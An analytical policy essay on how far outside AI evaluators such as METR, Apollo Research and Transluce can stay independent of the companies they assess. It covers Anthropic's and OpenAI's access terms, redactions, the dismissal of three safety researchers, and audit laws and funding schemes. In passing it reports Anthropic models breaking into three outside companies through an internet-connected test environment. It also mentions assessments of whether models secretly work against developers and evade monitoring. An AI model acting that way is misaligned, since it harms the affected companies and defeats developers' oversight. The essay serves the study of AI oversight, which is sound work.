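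The best evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on is a review from May 2026. Anthropic had published a report in February on the risks from its own models, and METR (2026) judged that the part it reviewed did not adequately support that part's conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its models were used, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had failed to address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research.

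Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so it evidently did not treat one unfavourable review as a reason to cut METR off. But this is a single case, and METR had only criticised Anthropic's reasoning. An evaluator willing to do that might still hesitate to report a discovery that would stop a product.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Before the announcement, researchers had worried that AI companies could gain too much influence over independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information.

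METR is so far alone in the top tier of a three-tier system, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes from TechCrunch's reporting:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (SecureBio and others) | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest (METR) | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can ask for defined redactions |

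In METR's case, Anthropic may redact material such as customer data, information that lawyers must keep confidential, and certain details of how it builds its models. METR can publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material itself. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

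The lowest tier offers much weaker protection. SecureBio's rule against redacting poor results is less useful if the developer can block the entire report.

Anthropic compared its top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Anthropic, by contrast, admitted METR voluntarily. A right to publish without approval protects METR's current report, but Anthropic could still refuse it access for the next one.

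Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticises the comparison for another reason. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience, and he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some problems unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other companies would do the same. Both may be right, because six people can investigate a few questions well, but their silence about everything else is no reason for reassurance.

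### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published an investigation into how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. AI that helps build better AI could accelerate progress, a process called recursive self-improvement. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

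Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, records of how much code its staff and AI agents produced, and about 15 interviews with important staff. The interviews covered a wide range of agreed topics but excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

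METR looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An honest evaluator that had stopped earlier or seen fewer documents could have reached a different conclusion.

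METR also relied on Anthropic, the company it was assessing, for some of the work. Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data, did analysis and commented on the results. METR believed these two knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company. Their help probably made the report better informed, but it also meant outsiders had to trust figures that Anthropic's own staff had partly prepared. Nobody did an independent back-check like those in Gujarat.

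METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. According to Mowshowitz, the agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything. METR could respond only by describing its access, saying that Anthropic had removed material, and stating whether its findings depended on that material. Some of the most important findings did depend on it.

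This right to redact was much wider than the one in Anthropic's October announcement. The investigation began months before METR published it, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. If so, METR's next report will be a better test of the October terms.

The redactions turned hard evidence into soft information. METR could examine Anthropic's internal figures, but readers of the public version have only METR's judgement of what those figures mean. They can't check that judgement, so they learn something from it only if they trust METR. The same would be true if the judgement were reassuring.

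The public version retains some evidence, including that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Staff also reported large gains from using AI, although METR found such reports hard to interpret.

The report is a weak test of whether METR would publish something against Anthropic's interests. Mowshowitz points out that its conclusions agree with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying, and a finding that Anthropic's models make its researchers much more productive could help the company sell those models. Less conveniently for Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. According to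 Mowshowitz, METR's team had also not expected a large acceleration, so the researchers are less likely to have simply confirmed what they or their donors already believed.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report. He suggests that Congress demand the full version. A regulator with a legal right to read the unredacted report could check METR's evidence without making Anthropic's secrets public.

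### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, all for work on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they did not:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves whom they interview |
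| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately its monitoring | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

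Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR's assessors will be able to use copies of the model saved at different points in the training run, along with records of its behaviour and of what OpenAI's monitoring detected. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will work on site and share their conclusions with the company and the public.

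The four assessors have different financial arrangements. METR takes no compensation for its assessments. Apollo Research normally asks for a market-rate fee, so OpenAI is probably paying it for the pilot, though press coverage of the agreement gives no amount. Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a delay before someone can move between a monitor and the company it monitored.

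Goodfire is the least like an independent monitor. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems, although it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An offer of that size would far exceed any plausible evaluation fee. It would be a contingent side payment only if it depended on what Goodfire reported, and nothing in the story suggests that it did. But if the two companies expected to resume the talks, outsiders would have reason to discount even an honest favourable report.

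### Redactions and what employees say

Apollo's agreement shows most fully what OpenAI can keep out of a report. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe Apollo's working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

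Stricter rules apply to what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of information that has no other source, such as an engineer's opinion that managers ignore warnings.

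The right to report a refusal is less useful the more often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose one in five statements that Apollo wants to publish would reveal a problem. If OpenAI refused to confirm 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones, a refusal would raise the chance that there was a problem from 20% to 50%. If it refused 80% of both kinds, readers would learn nothing from a refusal. A company with something to hide therefore has a reason to keep harmless matters secret too. The same applies to redactions, which are easier to interpret when the agreement restricts them to a few categories.

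OpenAI also decides whom Apollo can speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects to this because outside researchers learn what they have missed by talking to employees. She also notes that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other, and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees.

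### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The most common criticism is that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones cites METR's October proposal that outside investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was less expansive than this. The magazine argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors examine and can set different terms for each of them.

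Mowshowitz is more positive about the agreements but agrees that they do not fulfil the promise. He considers all four assessors good choices and welcomes OpenAI's decision to let them in without being forced to. It worries him that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He fears the company is retreating from that stronger commitment but hopes the pilots are a step towards it.

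OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for checking the company's safety claims.

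This dispute is partly about breadth and depth. An assessor that investigates one question with good data may learn more than one with free access to the offices but no clear task. The harder problem is who picks the question. If two of a company's ten training runs went badly, an assessor that picks one at random has a 20% chance of choosing a bad run. If the company knows which runs those are and makes the choice itself, it can reduce that chance to zero and avoid an embarrassing report, however strict or respected the assessor is.

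OpenAI's choice for METR does not look like an attempt to do this. The company selected its largest reinforcement learning run to date, where a serious problem would matter a great deal, and METR will set its own priorities within that run. Under the agreement, OpenAI still decides whether METR can examine other runs.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, several weeks before it announced the assessors. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them.

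Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

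OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

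The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss, and a company that opens its records to outsiders needs some rules about who may share what. But an accusation without details is hard to answer.

In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but METR was among the assessors in November. Korbak still thought the terms confirmed part of his fear. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company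 now wanted to abandon quietly.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in pay and shares if dismissed, and thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 1% chance of dismissal. The conversation has an expected cost of $20,000 and earns the employee nothing. Clear rules would reduce that cost for anyone willing to follow them. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, similarly wrote that embedded evaluation depends on trust between safety researchers, executives and evaluators.

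OpenAI's approved list could add to the problem. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a firm can threaten a monitor effectively only if it can tell when the monitor has reported something. Here the potential informants are employees, and a company that approves each interview knows which of them have spoken to the assessors. If a damaging finding followed, the company would have few people to suspect. Letting assessors privately interview a large random sample of staff would make any one source harder to identify, including employees who asked for a meeting themselves.

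### Access, renewal and prestige as payment

Access is an unusual kind of side payment because it may cost the company much less than it is worth to the evaluator. In Tirole's model, a bribe loses value in transfer, which cuts the reward outsiders must offer from 100 to 60 in the earlier example. Free tokens may raise that reward instead. If spare computing capacity costs a company 20 and is worth 100 to an evaluator, the evaluator receives five units of value for each unit the company spends, and the reward needed to outbid the company would rise from 100 to 500.

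In practice, the company could gain only limited influence by providing tokens and access, because an evaluator can use only so many tokens and sharing internal records risks leaks. Outsiders therefore need only offer more than the evaluator would lose if the company withdrew both. If an evaluator values its tokens and access at 80, a reward of just over 80 would be enough, provided the company had nothing else to offer.

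This matters only if the access depends on the findings. METR gained access and prestige from Anthropic's October announcement before it had published anything under the new terms, so those benefits could not depend on its next report, but a second term could. Suppose an evaluator values another year inside a company at $5 million, including research that it could not do elsewhere. If it expects a harsh report to lower its chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, reporting honestly costs it $1.5 million on average, as it did for the evaluator hoping for a repeat contract. The evaluator has this incentive to soften its report even if its estimate is wrong.

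The main incentive against softening a report is the evaluator's reputation. Donors support METR because they expect accurate reports, and they would probably give less if they learned that it had softened one. If exposure would cost the evaluator in the example $10 million in donations, a 15% chance of it would be enough to make honesty the better choice. Redactions weaken this incentive because a softened report is less likely to come to light when readers cannot see the evidence. If the chance of exposure fell to 5%, the evaluator would need to have $30 million at stake for honesty to remain the better choice.

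The company may also want a strict evaluator. California sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, in the same week that OpenAI named its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company under that much suspicion gains little from a clean report by an evaluator that nobody trusts. This may be why both companies chose METR despite its record of criticism. But the lawsuit also gives OpenAI more reason to worry about an unfavourable finding, because California could try to use it in court.

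An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. If OpenAI ended its agreement with METR, METR would still have its work at Anthropic, so a threat to end the agreement would put less pressure on METR than on an evaluator that worked with only one company. This protection is limited because few companies develop the most advanced models. A harsh report about one company might also make the others more cautious about letting the evaluator in, or it might convince them that the evaluator's approval is worth having.

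Short pilots make renewal more important. An assessor that expects to leave for good after four months has no future access to protect, much like Acemoglu's auditor in the last year before a compulsory change. But if the four months are a trial for a longer relationship, nearly all the arrangement's value lies in the next agreement, which the company will decide on after reading the first report. A company could remove the incentive to protect future access by committing to the next term and its access before seeing any findings. OpenAI has said it intends to deepen its relationships with assessors, but that leaves it free to decide which of the four to invite back.

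## AI audit laws and rival proposals for who pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators voluntarily and negotiated the terms themselves. American lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI audits, but most of these rules let the AI company choose and pay its own auditor. Critics would rather have an insurer, a common fund or the government pay. Each alternative removes some, but not all, of the inducements a company can offer an auditor.

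### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists it as pending before a House committee. The bill would require two kinds of audit.

A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess AI developers. The company's safety measures pass if the IVO judges that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic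 risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The company | The company, from the licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The company | Presumably the company, which must "retain" the IVO |
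| Who gets the report | The company, which publishes a redacted version within 30 days | The company and the government at the same time; the company publishes a redacted version within 30 days |
| Independence rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results | The IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry; the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules |
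| If the auditor gets it wrong | The rules for these audits set no penalty for the auditor | It can lose its licence; victims can sue only for wilful misconduct |

The government gets the IVO's report at the same time as the company, so the company could not negotiate over a finished report before officials read it, although it could still discuss drafts with the IVO. The company could redact trade secrets and a few other kinds of information from the public version, but the Commerce Department could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic did not have that protection.

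The bill would also make access less useful as a side payment. A company would have to give its IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems the IVO reasonably needs, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If refusing a request counted as one violation, hiding a record for 100 days would bring at most $100 million in fines, much less than a delay costing $2 billion, though a court could order the company to comply. But the bill's rules for IVOs set no minimum term, so a company could replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

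The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would work as a back-check if a different team did it without warning, but the bill doesn't require either condition.

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This rule penalises IVOs for missing problems, but it also gives them a reason to recommend every remedy they can think of. The department may find it hard to prove that an IVO missed a problem, because the balance of a model's benefits and risks is soft information.

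The main threat to a licensed IVO would be losing its licence, because lawsuits would add little. After a catastrophe, victims could sue only if the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, the threat of a lawsuit stops an auditor from staying silent to keep a client. There is a practical case for the immunity, since a small evaluator could not compensate the victims of a billion-dollar disaster, and the risk of ruin might keep good evaluators out of the market.

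How much the licence is worth depends on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose each client brings $1 million in profit a year for ten years, or $10 million in all, ignoring interest. If an honest adverse report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, it costs the IVO $5 million on average. Hiding the finding puts the whole licence at risk:

| Number of clients | Value of the licence | Chance of losing it that makes honesty worthwhile |
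|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 50% |
| 3 | $30 million | 17% |
| 10 | $100 million | 5% |

Few companies are large enough to need an IVO under the bill, so many IVOs would probably be near the top of this table. The calculation also leaves out anything the company might offer besides repeat business.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. A company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Gujarat's experience suggests that this power should make audits matter more, but it also makes an adverse report more expensive for the company, which raises the bribe it would be willing to pay.

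### State laws and the White House Accord

The Institute for Law & AI wrote that California's SB 813 had failed, but the legislature's record, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), shows that it became law on 9 September 2026. The version the institute describes, which did fail, would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits. The state's Attorney General would have approved private certifiers, and if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

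The law that passed, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does much less. It requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising IVOs by 2028, but no company has to hire one. A company that wants an audit chooses the IVO and may pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the results. The IVO must be free of the company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking into account misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping.

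Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding. The law does not require it to report its findings about the companies it audited. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A company that expects a bad result can therefore avoid an audit, and outsiders won't know whether it was worried about the result or just didn't want to pay.

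AB 1405, a companion law that covers AI auditors more generally, also passed on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The 2025 version created an official list of AI auditors and set minimum standards for audits that state law requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A March 2026 version prohibited conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary.

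The 2025 version also let members of the public report misconduct by an auditor. Such complaints are most useful when they come from people who have seen the evidence, such as a junior evaluator whose finding the firm dropped. The state expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it does not by itself change who chooses or pays them.

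The Institute for Law & AI considers Connecticut to have gone further than other states. A law enacted in spring 2026 creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Developers would typically choose and pay their IVO, and they would have reason to prefer a lenient one because its certificate would be cheaper to get and still help in a lawsuit.

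The FRONTIER Act could override some state rules. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, and names Illinois SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passes the clause, Illinois will probably have to let the federal government decide who audits the largest developers and on what terms. California's SB 813 may be less affected because it imposes no duties on developers.

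The voluntary White House Accord gives outsiders less protection than a law could. If embedded assessments like OpenAI's are enough to meet its commitments, a company can choose its own assessors and negotiate their terms. The assessors don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke for poor work, and a company that broke its commitment by ending an assessment early would not necessarily be breaking the law.

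### The case for licensed private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. AI policy researcher Dean Ball supports a similar system that he calls private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

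Supporters argue that governments cannot write good safety rules for a technology they understand less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Private verifiers could update their methods faster, and competition would give them a reason to do so.

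Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the current system depends too much on companies' willingness to disclose (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They give the example of Anthropic's models, which broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody noticed for months, and the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield expect a legal audit requirement to create steady demand for evaluators, so that more experts would work outside AI companies.

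These are good arguments for outside verification, but they do not explain why the developer should choose the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI objects that an IVO has a financial reason to keep its standards low if its customers are the companies it certifies. Verifiers would compete to offer what developers value, which may include technical skill but is also likely to include speed, low fees and a good chance of passing.

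Fathom (2026) replies that the government can revoke an IVO's licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". Revocation works well for frequent failures, but if a lenient IVO left a 1% chance of disaster each year, the government would wait 100 years on average for a disaster to expose the leniency. Smaller incidents might reveal the problem sooner. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

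The government could also license private verifiers without letting developers choose among them. It could assign a licensed IVO by lot, as Gujarat assigns pollution auditors, or require an insurer or a common fund to hire one. These changes would leave verifiers free to compete on their methods. The main alternatives differ in what an AI company could still offer the evaluator:

| Who hires and pays the evaluator | What the company can no longer offer | What it can still offer | New risk |
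|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer | The fee and the next audit | Jobs, shares, consulting, extra access | The insurer ignores losses above the policy limit |
| A common industry fund | The fee and the next audit | Jobs, shares, consulting, extra access | AI companies influence the fund as a group |
| A regulator | The fee and the next audit | Jobs, shares, consulting, extra access | Political pressure and budget cuts |
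| Nobody: government staff do the audit | The fee, the next audit and consulting | Later jobs | Political pressure and a shortage of skilled staff |

Under any of these arrangements, conflict-of-interest rules could ban evaluators from owning shares in the companies they evaluate or consulting for them, and a legal right of access could stop a company from rewarding evaluators it likes with better access. It is harder to stop evaluators from favoring a company because they hope to work there later.

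### Making an insurer pay

The Institute for Law & AI would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a serious flaw would have to pay for some of the damage. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have immunity from most claims for such damage.

Insurers have reduced risks this way before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how America's first fire insurance mutual, founded by Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. (Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.) The Institute for Law and AI points out that an insurer benefits from every risk its customers avoid after buying a policy, which is why car insurers offer safety training and monitor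 driving electronically.

Insurance may also make a finding less expensive for the company. If the insurer responds to a flaw by raising the premium by $50 million, the company would pay no more than that to hide it, but it might pay up to $2 billion if the same finding caused a delay costing $2 billion. This difference disappears if no insurer will cover the model, because the company could not release it without the required insurance.

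An insurer might be lenient if it also sold the AI company property and cyber insurance, since being strict could lose it that business, much as Arthur Andersen stood to lose its consulting income from Enron. An insurer would also have little reason to publish a flaw it found, since a public report could help victims win claims that the insurer would have to pay. The public might therefore get safer models but learn little about them, unless the law also required the insurer to report to a regulator.

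The biggest limitation of insurance is that the insurer cannot lose more than the policy covers. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The public loses an average of $1 billion a year, but the insurer loses only $10 million. Finding and fixing the flaw for $20 million would be well worth it for the public but not for the insurer. If the flaw could cause at most $500 million in harm, the insurer would bear the whole loss, and its incentives would match the public's much better. Insurance therefore suits ordinary accidents better than the catastrophes that most worry AI regulators.

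Insurers may not be able to judge the risk yet either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether those customers have safety controls. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify customers' security. Freedman and Hadfield think IVOs would give insurers the information they lack. The two proposals are compatible if the insurer hires the IVO.

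### Who covers the largest losses

Governments or investors could cover losses that ordinary insurance does not. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers of the largest models pay risk-based fees and the government covers the damage from a disaster. This would let the government influence developers directly instead of through private insurers. The programme would still need evaluators to estimate each developer's risk, and a developer would have a reason to influence them because a lower estimate would reduce its fee. Trout acknowledges that the financial incentive fails for risks to human existence, since no government would survive to pay.

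AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but they can lose the money if a specified disaster happens. The cover therefore does not depend on an insurer staying solvent, but investors have little reason to care about losses larger than the amount they put in. Whoever decides whether a disaster meets the bond's conditions would become another monitor with a conflict to manage, because investors would want the answer to be no and the developer would want yes.

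AI companies could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each company partly liable for the catastrophic failures of its peers, which would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps set up a mutual insurer. Many large American law firms already insure themselves through mutual insurers, although they compete for clients. Rival AI companies have the expertise to find flaws that an ordinary insurer would miss.

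But companies have conflicting interests when they monitor their rivals. A company might exaggerate a flaw in a competitor's model to delay the model's release, or use an inspection to learn the competitor's secrets. With only a few companies in the group, they might also agree to be lenient with one another, which is the exchange of favours that Leppamaki studied. If five companies share a loss equally, each bears 20% of the damage from a rival's model. That gives each company a reason to report a serious danger, but a weaker reason than the public has.

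### A levy on AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would take the choice of evaluator away from individual companies. Each company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from a top company. Even $10 million would pay for 33 evaluations at the $300,000 fee used in earlier examples, so fees would probably not be the main constraint.

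An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate between companies after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. The proposal also calls for penalties for companies that retaliate, although a private fund would probably need legal backing to enforce them. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

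Gujarat also paid its auditors from a pool, as part of the reform that greatly reduced false reports. A voluntary AI fund would protect auditors less, because a company could stop contributing after an adverse report. If five companies paid equal shares, one withdrawal would cost the fund 20% of its income. That is a smaller loss than an evaluator suffers when its only client leaves, but the fund's managers would still notice it. If all five companies disliked the reports, they could end the fund by withdrawing together.

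A compulsory levy would stop companies from threatening to withdraw. They could still lobby over who runs the fund, what standards evaluators must meet and how much money it gets. This lobbying seems easier to monitor than influence through private contracts with each evaluator, since a fund can publish its rules and appointments. The levy still would not remove a company's influence over an evaluator who hoped to work there later.

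### Paying from public funds

A regulator could hire private evaluators and recover the cost from AI companies through fees. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend the fee to cover audits and have the Commerce Department choose the IVO. The department could then give a strict IVO more work even if the companies objected, although a department that wanted American models released quickly might prefer a lenient one.

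Government staff could also do some of the audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mainly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies took a larger part when the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and other people could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors.

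Because advanced AI shares the features associated with public involvement, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. They think private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient at reviewing companies' management and security, and at running tests that only send a model prompts and read its answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Stein and colleagues propose funding both public and private evaluators from a mix of taxes and industry fees.

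This study describes who audits other industries but does not measure whether the audits work. Governments may inspect aircraft themselves because officials do it better or because of old political decisions that nobody has revisited, and with nine cases it is hard to tell which. The recommendation for AI therefore rests mostly on the argument that an official has no fee to lose and can handle secrets that companies would not share with a private firm.

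A government inspector may still hope to work for an AI company later. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join the companies they assessed to regulators who do the same. Suppose the company job would pay $4 million more than government work over several years. If an adverse report lowers the inspector's chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the inspector $400,000 on average. The inspector has this incentive even if the company has made no offer and doesn't know the inspector is interested.

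Requiring inspectors to wait before taking such a job would help. If a two-year wait made the inspector only a quarter as likely to get the job, whatever the report said, the expected cost of honesty would fall to $100,000. But the wait would also make it harder to recruit people who want to work at AI companies later, and governments already pay much less than those companies do. Some inspectors may have the opposite incentive, to impress future employers by finding flaws that are hard to detect. Higher public salaries would make a later job less attractive, and sending two inspectors with different career plans would make it harder for either to hide a finding.

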